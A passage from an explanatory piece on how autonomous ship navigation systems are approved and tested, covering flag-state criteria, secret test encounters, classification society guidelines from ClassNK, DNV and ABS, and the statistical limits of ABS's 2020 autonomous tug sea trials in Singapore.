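The navigation chapter requires timely action that follows the COLREGs and is based on an assessment of the risk. Avoiding one ship must not create an intolerable risk to another. This requirement is useful because many indices ignore third ships.

The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. But the chapters on approval, system design and navigation don't set a number of test encounters or an acceptable collision rate. The developer agrees on the criteria with the flag state. In principle, a developer could offer the agent's score on the index it was trained on as evidence that it is safe. A flag state could prevent this by choosing some of the measures and encounters itself and keeping them secret from the developer until the test.

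Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, are supplying some of the detail. The Japanese society ClassNK revised its guidelines in 2025, and Autonomous Ship Conference's *Introduction to the ClassNK guidelines for autonomous navigation systems* (2025) describes an annex with methods for evaluating safety in simulation. DNV, a Norwegian society, has a set of class notations for autonomous navigation, called AROS, but flag and coastal states have the final say. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* describes a project that developed metrics and simulators for testing such systems, with trials on a ferry in the Oslo fjord. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) assigns risk levels based on the degree of supervision and the possible consequences.

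In an earlier case, surveyors from the American classification society ABS watched simulation tests of an autonomous tug and then sea trials in the Port of Singapore in October 2020, and ABS gave the technology an approval in principle. The sea trials covered an overtaking, a head-on meeting and a crossing. If the tug sailed each encounter once, three successes would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, so any evidence about rare failures had to come from the simulations.
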